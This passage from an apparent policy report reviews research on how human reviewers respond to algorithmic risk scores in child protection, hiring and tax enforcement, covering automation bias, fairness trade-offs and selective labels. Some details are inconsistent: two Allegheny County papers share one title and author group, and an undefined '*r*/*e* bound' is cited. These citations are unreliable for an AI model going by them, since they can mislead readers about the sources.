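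The property tax study fits both explanations. Dakar's officials supported an algorithm that took over a difficult task, and they had little knowledge of their own for it to displace. Even an accurate score can fail to lead to action. The IGC describes tax data from an Indian state where machine learning could identify ghost firms, which exist only on paper, but did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. The models had learned from indicators that did not match what officials could legally act on. An inspector who has seen several such cases collapse has good reason to give the next one a low *s*, even if the firm is probably fake.

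Doing nothing also has different consequences in field inspections and on-screen reviews. In Boston, a recommendation counted as rejected if the inspector ran out of time, and the restaurant went onto the next list. A Home Office caseworker had to tick a reason to reject a recommendation. Low rates of following recommendations in the field and high rates of accepting them on a screen may therefore both reflect many cases that nobody really considered.

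None of these studies directly tests whether officials resist scores because following them adds work. A tax authority could test this by randomly assigning returns to two groups with equally accurate scores. In the first group, the auditor would normally do nothing, and a high score would recommend opening an audit. In the second, an audit would already be assigned, and a low score would recommend closing it. If workload matters, auditors should follow recommendations to close audits far more often than recommendations to open them. The authority could also give each auditor some firms in a trade they know well and some in a trade they do not, to see how much of the remaining resistance comes from the auditors' own knowledge.

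## Can reviewers tell when a score is wrong?

Boston's inspectors freely disagreed with the algorithms and probably found fewer violations as a result. Disagreement helps only when staff reject wrong scores at a higher rate than right ones. If most scores are right, that rate may have to be much higher.

Suppose a tool raises 1,000 flags, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 40% of the wrong flags and 20% of the right ones. The reviewer removes 40 wrong flags but also discards 180 good ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 240. Let *a* be the share of wrong flags that the reviewer rejects, *b* the share of right flags they reject, and *e* the share of flags that is wrong. More than half of the rejections have to be correct for review to reduce mistakes, so it helps only when

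*a*/*b* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If one flag in ten is wrong, a reviewer has to reject wrong flags at more than nine times the rate of right ones to improve on accepting every flag. The required ratio is lower if wrongly approving a flag does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If it did nine times as much harm, the reviewer would only need to reject wrong flags at a slightly higher rate than right ones.

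To measure *a* and *b*, a researcher has to know which scores were wrong. An agency could plant errors for this purpose, but the best existing evidence comes from child protection in the United States.

### Why child protection

Child protection agencies take reports of suspected abuse or neglect from teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives. Staff have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. In several counties they also see a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculates largely from the family's past contact with public services. Researchers can compare the score with the decision and with what investigators or hospitals later recorded about the child. In one county, a fault made the tool display wrong scores. Another county let researchers choose at random which families' scores staff would see.

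Wrong scores are probably easier to catch in child welfare work than in regulatory enforcement. Every child welfare case starts with somebody's account of what has happened to a child, and the scoring tools do not use that account. A tax return, by contrast, may reach a reviewer only because an algorithm flagged it, and the reviewer may have little to read that the algorithm has not already used.

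Staff also have more time and support than many reviewers of flags. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied teams in Douglas County, Colorado, that had three hours of training on the tool and discussed each report for about 12 minutes on average. The paper contrasts these caseworkers with law enforcement officers, who have to decide faster and more spontaneously. Finally, staff have a strong reason to look beyond a low score, because a child may die if they wrongly dismiss a report.

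### The fault in Allegheny County

In August 2016, the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its call workers a risk score. The tool predicted how likely each child was to be removed from home and how likely somebody was to report the child again. It displayed the highest result for any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a call worker could still close it if a supervisor approved.

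The county later found that the tool had miscalculated some scores. When the tool looked up a family's records, the database sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Some scores differed even without an error, because staff may learn during a case that a different adult was responsible.

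The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, studied the fault again with a more robust method in a later paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They count 10,946 reports after the launch for which staff saw a score and were free to decide.

| | Screen showed a mandatory flag | Screen showed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

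The fault mostly hid flags. Of the 2,849 reports that should have shown a flag, 69% did not, while only 4% of the flags that staff saw were wrong. The displayed score was exactly right in only 22% of reports, though most errors were small.

Staff investigated about 77% of the reports that should have had a flag, whether or not the flag appeared. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases in that range.

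The evidence on wrong flags is much weaker. In the 2020 paper, staff chose not to investigate 43% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 34% of all flagged cases. The difference is in the right direction but small. If the 43% comes from about as few reports as the 41 in the later paper, it has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, and the difference could easily be chance. This gap in the evidence matters for regulatory enforcement because reviewers of flagged firms see the wrong flags but may never see the cases that should have been flagged.

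Since so few flags were miscalculated, most of the flags that staff rejected must have been calculated correctly. The *r*/*e* bound does not help here, because staff rejected far more flags than the fault had created. But rejecting a correctly calculated flag was not necessarily a mistake, because the prediction could still be misleading about a particular child. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions of the tool dropped one of its two predictions, that of new reports, because a high score could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect.

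### Correcting an error without noticing it

Call workers could make the right decision without realising that a score was wrong, because they had the caller's account and could open the family's records, where the correct history still appeared. A worker who relied on these would investigate a dangerous case even if the tool had scored it too low.

Staff do not seem to have reached this result by ignoring the score altogether. After the tool launched, they investigated 77% of the cases that called for a flag, up from 65% of similar cases before. For all other cases, the share fell from 61% to 49%. Fogliato and colleagues were surprised that the investigation rate for the riskiest cases rose when so many of the flags were missing. They point out that most of these cases still had fairly high displayed scores, and that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in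 general.

The fault did not affect cases at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from the details of the case. This does not undermine the main finding, because staff who blindly followed the score would have treated cases with the same displayed score alike. But it is hard to tell how many errors staff would catch if errors were spread evenly across cases.

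The tool did not show reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had shown a summary of the data behind each score, since a zero for a family with a long history would have looked odd. But they warn that staff might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, which would have made missed cases more likely.

Many of the call workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that, in the same kind of work, less experienced staff followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had made these decisions without a tool. This does not show that newcomers accepted more wrong scores, and they may have more to gain from a score. But if staff learn to catch errors by working without a score, an agency could lose that ability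 as its senior staff leave.

### The effect of needing approval

Call workers rejected about a third of flags, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign in 2020. Polish job centre clerks, by contrast, changed fewer than 1% of their algorithm's results.

In the later, more cautious paper, Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual call worker. The odds that staff would investigate were about 2.4 times as high for wrongly flagged cases as for comparable cases with a correct score and no flag. Investigations of the wrongly flagged cases also seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' chosen 1% significance threshold (p = 0.02 for the first), and both rest on the same 41 reports. They describe the results as a slight tendency towards automation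 bias.

If the tendency is real, the extra step may have discouraged staff from rejecting a flag. But the word "mandatory" or supervisors who refused to let a case close could have had the same effect. Final decisions do not show whether a call worker never objected or was overruled by a supervisor.

### A score that staff used but did not follow

The trial by Grimon and Mills tested the effect of giving staff a score that was informative but incomplete. It covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They read out the allegation and then looked up the score, which was available only for a randomly chosen group of families. The score summarised past records that staff could have looked up themselves, and it did not use the new allegation.

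Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). These effects are small and fairly uncertain. The number of investigations did not change, so the benefit probably came from choosing different children to investigate.

Staff did not choose those children by following the score. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see the score than when it could not. An earlier draft had reported that the tool made staff slightly less likely to investigate children with high scores. Grimon and Mills now attribute that result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow groups that never consulted the tool, and they have removed these cases from the analysis.

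Staff seem to have become better at judging which children were in danger. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, and 6% when it did not. The most relevant comparison for human review is among children who scored 20, the maximum, but whom the team decided not to investigate. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when the team did not have the tool, and about 0.1 above when it did (p = 0.07 for the difference). The children whom teams chose not to investigate despite seeing the highest score usually turned out to be at little more than average risk.

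Reviewers had good reasons not to investigate some cases with high scores. The law barred an investigation if the new allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect, however long the family's history. And 30% of children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little.

When the score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams noted uncertainty or discussed the case for at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from having to piece together the family's history, so they could give more attention to the current allegation. This fits the evidence, although the score may also have helped just by reminding staff that history matters.

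Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm alone had chosen the same number of children. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did not clearly do better than staff who had the score. But the trial compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one, and nobody knew in advance which scores were wrong, so it cannot show what share of wrong scores the teams caught.

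### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

Another county in the western United States could display scores in its morning meetings but not in its afternoon ones, because of a limitation in its case management system. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference as a natural experiment in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. Their data cover about 130,000 child-report pairs from 2020 to 2023. Teams had an hour for up to four reports, or about 15 minutes each.

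Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score made staff less likely to investigate low-risk reports and had no effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were modest and faded over time, even though staff consulted the score increasingly often. They may have learned from the score or learned to disregard it.

The details of these results are not reliable. The paper describes a method that compares the change in morning decisions after the tool's launch with the change in afternoon decisions. According to its limitations section, however, the researchers could not use this method because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating morning and afternoon meetings before the launch. The main results instead compare reports where staff used the score with reports where they did not. Because using it was voluntary, the two groups may have differed in other ways. An appendix compares reports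 by whether the score was available, and finds that investigations of high-risk reports rose relative to those of the lowest-risk reports, which did not happen in the main results. The two analyses agree only that the tool did not come close to determining the decisions.

Haim and Vaithianathan also looked at reports just above and below the cut-offs where the display changed colour. Most colour changes made no difference, but investigations increased where the display turned from orange to red, the highest category. Staff may therefore have treated the red label as a recommendation, although the county had deliberately not told them what to do in each category.

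The researchers point out that the model predicted removals from home better than the staff's decisions did, and suggest that agencies could require staff to investigate every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons not to. This rule might correct careless rejections, but Allegheny's mandatory flag worked in a similar way, and its staff showed signs of automation bias when the flag was wrong. In addition, the model predicts removal within two years, while staff have to decide whether the current allegation justifies an investigation.

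### How caseworkers explained disagreement

Decision records show whether staff agreed with a score but not what they thought of it. Eiermann and colleagues obtained transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, in which teams discussed 207 reports. Only some teams had access to scores, and these teams were told to make a first judgement, look at the score and then make their final decision.

When the score matched their first judgement, caseworkers acknowledged it and moved on, and the researchers never saw them question it. They dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative, and one caseworker called them "useless". They paid attention to very high and very low scores, but when one contradicted their view, they usually looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering.

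Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. They said the score relied too heavily on the past and could not reflect recent events, such as a divorce or a parent stopping medication. In one case, they decided against an investigation despite a score of 19, because the agency had already looked into the family's earlier problems. Other objections rested on a misunderstanding. Several caseworkers attributed high or low scores to a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use. Some admitted they had not read the training materials or did not know what data went into the score.

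Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered the unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a caseworker saw a score of 20 and contacted colleagues who were already dealing with the child. Another team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score".

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but with so few cases, they could have missed a moderate one. By our calculation, a score of 15 could still have raised the odds of an investigation by about 80% compared with a score of 5. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have affected what they said.

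Making a judgement before seeing the score protected these teams from simply adopting it. But, like the Dutch police officers, they were least likely to question a wrong score when it matched their own judgement.

### What reviewers need, and who has it

Reviewers seem to catch errors mainly when they have information that the tool lacks and enough time to use it. Allegheny's call workers had the caller's account and the original records, and the Colorado teams had the new allegation. Grimon and Mills report that the agency in their trial limited the tool's data, partly to remind staff that their own knowledge still mattered. None of these studies varied the information or time that staff had, so the conclusion depends on comparing settings that also differed in other ways.

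Group discussion may help, but it is probably not essential. Grimon and Mills could not detect a larger reduction in harm when more people took part, and in Allegheny the decision started with a single call worker. Experience deciding without a score may matter more, and so may knowing what data the tool uses.

Some enforcement staff clearly have extra information. SEC examiners can request trading records, and restaurant inspectors see the kitchen. Home Office caseworkers have notes on each person but do not have to open them. A tax official who sees only the return that the model scored has much less information to add. That official might notice that the model misread a figure, but could not tell that an unusual deduction was genuine.

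We don't know how many enforcement offices give reviewers both the information and the time to spot wrong scores. Neither these studies nor the US inventories of government AI count such offices. Offices that send someone to a site or request new records are the most likely to provide both. Offices whose staff clear long lists of flags on a screen are the least likely, and if those staff have only a minute or two per case, the Allegheny results are a poor guide to how many errors they will catch.

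## Do reviewers put efficiency before fairness?

Reviewers with the time and information to spot a wrong score may still not want to correct it. The European Commission studied people who make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, January 2025) reports that they "often prioritised company interests over fairness". If inspectors and auditors did the same, they would let an unfair score stand whenever following it helped the agency find more breaches or close more cases.

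### Thirteen interviews

The claim about company interests comes from interviews and small workshops that the Commission's researchers held with 13 volunteers from their earlier online experiment. That experiment had 1,411 participants, all hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers stopped interviewing when they judged that more interviews would add nothing new.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, that the volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. This is a weaker claim than that professionals often put the company first. Their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), also lists as a main finding that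 reviewers often go along with an AI's bias when it suits their organisation's norms. But the experiment did not vary those norms, and the conference paper bases this finding on the interviews and the views of outside experts.

Thirteen interviews can show that some professionals think this way, but not how many. None of the volunteers was an enforcement official. Putting the employer first is different from putting efficiency first. If a bank has a strict policy against discrimination, a loyal employee might reject a profitable but unfair recommendation because the bank would want that.

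### What the 1,411 professionals did

The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to serve as applicants in the experiment. Each applicant added up sets of numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. Each also received a loan worth €4.30, which then tripled, and decided how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality and were less accurate, at 84.5% compared with just over 91%. Neither figure comes from a separate test group, so both may be too high.

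Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. A randomly chosen third had no AI, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third from the generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally, despite the warning. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. The generic AI gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. It shifted participants' choices against women and Italians.

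Participants did not follow either AI very closely, so their equal use of both does not necessarily mean they were indifferent to fairness. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, such as a plus against a minus, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The researchers paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. The experiment doesn't show people sacrificing fairness for results, because they gave up better results too.

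Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They also say participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices, a form of selective adherence, but their analysis only partly supports this. Participants who had said they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, but that preference had the same influence whether participants had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

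Participants may have ignored the AI for reasons unrelated to values. In the interviews, professionals doubted that an AI could judge how well someone had interviewed, and complained that they never learned whether it had been right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore give a tool's predictions too little weight and still check less carefully because of them.

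The shift against women and Italians is still a warning for enforcement agencies. An AI that changes only five choices in 100, but always in favour of men, can reverse a small average preference for women. An agency therefore cannot assume that a biased tool does no harm because staff often override it. In other respects, the experiment is very different from enforcement, since participants chose which of two strangers to reward, with a few euros at stake, rather than whether to penalise someone.

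### What the public means by fairness

The Commission's fair AI ignored gender and nationality, but a model that ignores both can still reject more women than men if, for example, it relies on income. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) calls ignoring such characteristics equal treatment and compares it with equal-impact algorithms, which reduce the differences between groups but may be less accurate. Support for the equal-impact algorithms fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew.

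Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, measured this trade-off in more detail with about 9,000 Americans. Each participant compared ten pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, that decided either whether to jail defendants before trial or whether to approve bank loans.

Participants saw how often people released by each decision-maker committed crimes, or how often borrowers failed to repay. They also saw what share of white people and what share of minority people each decision-maker had wrongly jailed or refused a loan. Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the difference between those two shares. The table shows how much a decision-maker's chance of being chosen fell when each measure worsened by one percentage point.

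| Measure that got worse by one point | Jail decisions | Loan decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or unpaid loans | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Minority people wrongly jailed or refused | 0.8 points | 3.6 points |
| White people wrongly jailed or refused | 0.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Difference between the two groups | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

In the jail scenario, participants valued closing a 20-point gap between the groups about as much as reducing both groups' rates of wrongful detention by three points. The results were similar whether they were judging humans or algorithms. When asked directly, about a quarter named fairness as their top priority, but even they gave the gap little weight in their choices.

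This is the clearest evidence that people put efficiency first, but it depends on an unusual definition of efficiency. Bansak and Paulson count wrongful detentions as inefficiency, though many people would call jailing someone by mistake unfair, whatever their race. Participants cared a good deal about such mistakes, and somewhat more when the victims belonged to a minority. They cared much less about whether the mistakes affected the two groups equally.

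The survey may also understate concern about equality, because participants had to work out the gap for themselves. Bansak and Paulson found no sign that participants who spent longer on the survey or had a degree gave equality more weight, which makes an understatement less likely but does not rule it out.

The participants were choosing who should make decisions, not reviewing cases. A reviewer sees one file at a time and normally has no figures on how often the tool wrongly flags each group, so even a reviewer who cares strongly about equal treatment may be unable to tell that the tool is unfair.

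### How a score can change priorities

Two older experiments suggest that a risk score can make decisions less equal without anyone intending it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 American online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Only some of the workers saw an algorithm's estimate.

When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the average estimate made without it, participants who saw the algorithm's estimate moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the algorithm's estimate was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for both groups. The racial difference appeared only where the two estimates were about ten points apart, so it may not be a general pattern.

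Participants also rated how fair the algorithm was. Their ratings were unrelated to the gap between its false positive rates for the Black and white defendants they had seen.

Participants in that experiment only made predictions. An official also has to decide how much weight to give risk against other aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or limiting the burden of an inspection on a small firm. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a score changes that balance. They randomly assigned 2,140 members of the public either to estimate risk or to make decisions, with or without a score. By comparing the groups, they could separate the score's effect on people's risk estimates from its effect on how much weight people gave to risk.

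In one scenario, participants decided on government loans for home improvements, which are meant to help people on low incomes. The score reduced their average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but they still rejected about 22% to 23% of applicants. The score had made them more cautious about the same level of risk. When they thought the risk was 30%, they rejected an estimated 8.7% of applicants without the score and 18.8% with it.

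In the other scenario, participants decided whether to jail defendants before trial. The score made them respond more strongly to differences in risk, so they jailed fewer people who seemed low-risk and more who seemed high-risk. Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only participants' estimates of risk.

| Simulated result | Score changes only risk estimates | Score also changes the weight given to risk |
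|---|---|---|
| Loan applications rejected | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Black defendants' detention rate minus white defendants' | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |

The change in how participants weighed risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, so the racial gap widened even though both groups were detained less. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs fewer detentions against equality.

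Participants who had seen a score gave risk more weight than those who had not, but they did not seem to notice the change. They even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Asking reviewers about their priorities may therefore reveal little about how they decide.

The participants were members of the public in 2018 and 2020, with no training or professional responsibility for the outcome. Green and Chen also had to use other participants' predictions to estimate how risky each case seemed to the people making decisions. But the task resembles regulatory enforcement in one important way, because a regulator's screen may show a number for the risk of a breach and none for the cost of an unnecessary inspection. Reviewers may give more weight to the aim that has a number.

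### An unfair mark with nothing to gain

People can also leave an unfair result in place even when this does not improve efficiency. In the experiment with Greek teachers, the fair mark was also the accurate one, and teachers gained nothing by leaving the wrong mark. They still corrected an overly harsh mark less fully when it carried an AI label.

Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers afterwards what they thought of the grader. In separate analyses, the grader's perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect and its perceived responsibility for 47%. Its perceived fairness accounted for about 9%, a result that could be due to chance. Teachers appear to have let harsh marks stand when they thought the grader was competent, whether or not they thought it was fair.

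That reading is uncertain for two reasons. Teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones, and they gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

The label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, teachers with postgraduate degrees and teachers who were confident with technology. It had no detectable effect on teachers who were older, had only a first degree or were less confident with technology, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differed between groups. If it did, an agency that assigned its most technically confident staff to review scores could make the problem worse.

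Some teachers commented on AI grading, and about three-quarters of the comments that expressed reservations were about moral issues, such as whether an AI could allow for a pupil's illness or learning difficulties. Like the Americans who named fairness as their top priority, teachers may care about fairness and still not act on it. But the teachers who commented were not necessarily the ones who left harsh marks unchanged.

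### What performance targets reward

None of these participants had a manager counting the cases they closed. In an agency, performance targets can lead reviewers to put efficiency first even if none of them prefer to, because the targets reward some results and ignore others.

Suppose an auditor has 200 hours. Auditing a sole trader takes 10 hours and recovers €2,000, while auditing a large company takes 100 hours and recovers €50,000. The auditor could close 20 cases and recover €40,000 from sole traders, or close two cases and recover €100,000 from companies. A target for cases closed therefore favours auditing sole traders, while a target for money recovered favours companies. Neither target accounts for whether people who are equally likely to have broken the rules are equally likely to be audited.

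Efficiency and fairness can conflict in the tool itself, but they don't have to. In Boston, both algorithms gave ethnic restaurants higher priority than inspectors did. In Dakar, the more accurate property valuations also made the tax fairer.

A target can also discourage reviewers from checking flags. Suppose a reviewer with an endless backlog spends one minute on a flag if they issue the penalty notice without opening the file, and 12 minutes if they read the file first. One flag in ten is wrong, and reading the file always reveals the mistake. In an hour, the reviewer can issue 60 notices without reading any files, or read five files and issue 4.5 notices on average.

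If the target counts only notices issued, reading files is a poor choice. Now suppose the agency deducts *k* notices from the reviewer's total for every wrong one. Six of the 60 unread notices are wrong, so the reviewer does better by reading only when

60 − 6*k* < 4.5

This means *k* has to be more than 9.25. If the agency learns of a mistake only when someone contests the notice, and half of those wrongly penalised do, *k* has to be more than 18.5.

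This could lead to unequal treatment even if the reviewer has no prejudice, because the reviewer gains most from reading the files of people who are likely to complain. A company with a tax adviser might then get a careful review, while a sole trader who would not know how to object is sent a notice that the reviewer has not read.

The most direct evidence about targets comes from Robodebt, Australia's 2016–2019 scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency, and often sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), investigations revealed that many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to internal policies and targets that put the number of notices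 before their accuracy.

Robodebt is closer to regulatory enforcement than hiring or lending are, because staff were looking for overpayments. However, the EDPS's brief account does not say what the targets were or how many notices went unchecked, so we cannot tell how much the targets mattered compared with other pressures on staff. The experiments above do not help, because none compared people working to different targets.

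The EDPS argues that reviewers need to be committed to reducing risks for everyone affected, and that the reviewers at Robodebt were motivated by performance goals instead. But performance goals would have given employees who thought the notices were unfair the same reason to issue them as employees who did not care, so the number of unchecked notices does not show which kind of employee was more common.

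Sometimes the reviewer's own priorities hardly matter. The EDPS notes that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding the profiling algorithm because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Where overrides were banned, a clerk could not put fairness first without breaking the manager's rule.

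## Breaches that never reach a reviewer

If an agency sends reviewers only the cases its tool flags, they can reject false positives but cannot catch false negatives, the breaches that the tool failed to flag. This is true even if they have time to read every file they receive and can override the tool freely. Allegheny County's call workers did not have this problem because they saw every report to the hotline, flagged or not.

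### What a good hit rate can hide

A hypothetical regulator oversees 10,000 firms, 600 of them in breach, and can inspect 500 a year. It visits the 500 firms with the highest scores and finds breaches at 200 of them, a hit rate of 40%. If it had picked 500 firms at random, it would have found breaches at about 30, so the score is useful. But the other 400 firms in breach, two-thirds of the total, are among the 9,500 that nobody visits.

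Reviewing the flags more carefully does little about this. A perfect reviewer would reject the 300 flags on compliant firms and keep the other 200, but would find none of the missing breaches. The regulator might find some of them by using the 300 spare visits on firms further down the ranking.

The regulator also has no record of the 400. It knows that it made 500 visits and found 200 breaches, but both could be true in very different situations.

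| Firms in breach, out of 10,000 | Breaches found | Hit rate | Breaches missed | Share of all breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 200 | 40% | 50 | 80% |
| 600 | 200 | 40% | 400 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 40% | 1,800 | 10% |

The regulator can tell these situations apart only by visiting some firms that the tool did not flag. Suppose it moves 50 of its 500 visits to firms drawn at random from the 9,500 unflagged firms. If the 50 flagged firms it drops are typical of the list, it finds 180 breaches in the remaining 450 visits. It finds about two more in the random visits, because 4.2% of the unflagged firms are in breach. The total falls from 200 to about 182, but the drop is smaller if the regulator skips the flagged firms with the lowest scores.

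In return for those 18 breaches, the regulator gets its only estimate of what the tool misses, and the estimate is rough. If two of the 50 random visits uncover a breach, the best guess is that 4% of the unflagged firms, or 380 firms, are in breach. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50 to 1,300 firms, which rules out the bottom row of the table but does not distinguish between the first two. The 50 visits also have a 12% chance of finding no breaches, and even then there could still be nearly 700 missed breaches.

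After ten years the regulator would have made 500 random visits, and if 21 of them had uncovered a breach, the interval would narrow to roughly 250 to 600. But the regulator can combine the years only if the firms and the tool have stayed much the same, so an agency that replaces its model every other year would have to start again each time.

### Learning only from cases the agency chose

The missing outcomes also affect the tool, because an agency normally trains the next version of its model on inspection results. It learns whether a firm was in breach only if it inspected that firm. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the known outcome that a model learns from.

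Suppose the regulator oversees 5,000 restaurants and 5,000 garages, with 300 breaches in each trade. Out of habit, it inspects 450 restaurants and 50 garages. The hit rate is 40% for both, so it finds 180 breaches in restaurants and 20 in garages. If analysts then train a model on data that counts every uninspected firm as compliant, restaurants will seem to break the rules nine times as often as garages (3.6% against 0.4%). The new model will give restaurants higher scores, inspectors will visit even more of them, and the next year's data will show a wider difference.

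Training the model only on inspected firms, where the two trades have the same hit rate, removes the false difference between them. But the model still has only 50 garages to learn from, and they are the ones that looked suspicious under the old approach. If garages commit a kind of breach that inspectors never looked for, retraining on these records will not reveal it.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes a related risk at the IRS. The division that audits refundable tax credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax owed, tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. It also uses past results to plan new audits. But it counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer never replied to its letters or sent too little evidence, so the figures combine these cases with proven errors.

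Suppose auditors examine 100 people in each of two groups. In the first, they confirm errors in 30 cases and get no reply in 25. In the second, everyone replies and they confirm errors in 45. The change rate counts both confirmed errors and non-replies, so it is 55% for the first group and 45% for the second. The first group therefore looks like the better target, even though auditors confirmed fewer errors in it. IRS officials told GAO that their research found Black taxpayers less likely to respond to the agency's letters. GAO warns that the division could end up selecting people who tend not to reply. This is a reasonable inference from how the measure works, but GAO did not measure the effect.

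### Who gets audited

Someone has to decide what a model should predict before it can find breaches. The IRS's selection algorithm has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreports, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). But people misreport in different ways, and a model built to detect one may miss another.

The clearest evidence concerns the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a refundable credit for workers on low to moderate incomes. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared audit rates by race, using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from people's names and neighbourhoods, then checked the method against records in which people had stated their own race. Their main results are for the 2014 tax year.

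"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than most people, but this does not fully explain the difference. Among EITC claimants alone, the IRS was still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to audit those who were Black. Selection for these audits was largely automated and did not use race, so prejudice among staff is an unlikely cause.

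The IRS audits a random sample of returns for research, checking nearly every line, so the results include returns that its usual methods would not have picked. Elzayn and colleagues used almost 72,000 of these audits to find out what the IRS was missing. They simulated several ways of choosing EITC claimants to audit, each covering 1.45% of claimants, the same share as the IRS audited. Two of the methods used a model's predictions, and two assumed perfect knowledge of what each audit would find, which no agency could have.

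| How the returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual underreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model designed to detect overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the actual gap, while one designed to detect all underreported tax reverses it. According to public documents, the IRS's main EITC selection program is, like the first model, designed to find people who do not qualify for the credits they claim.

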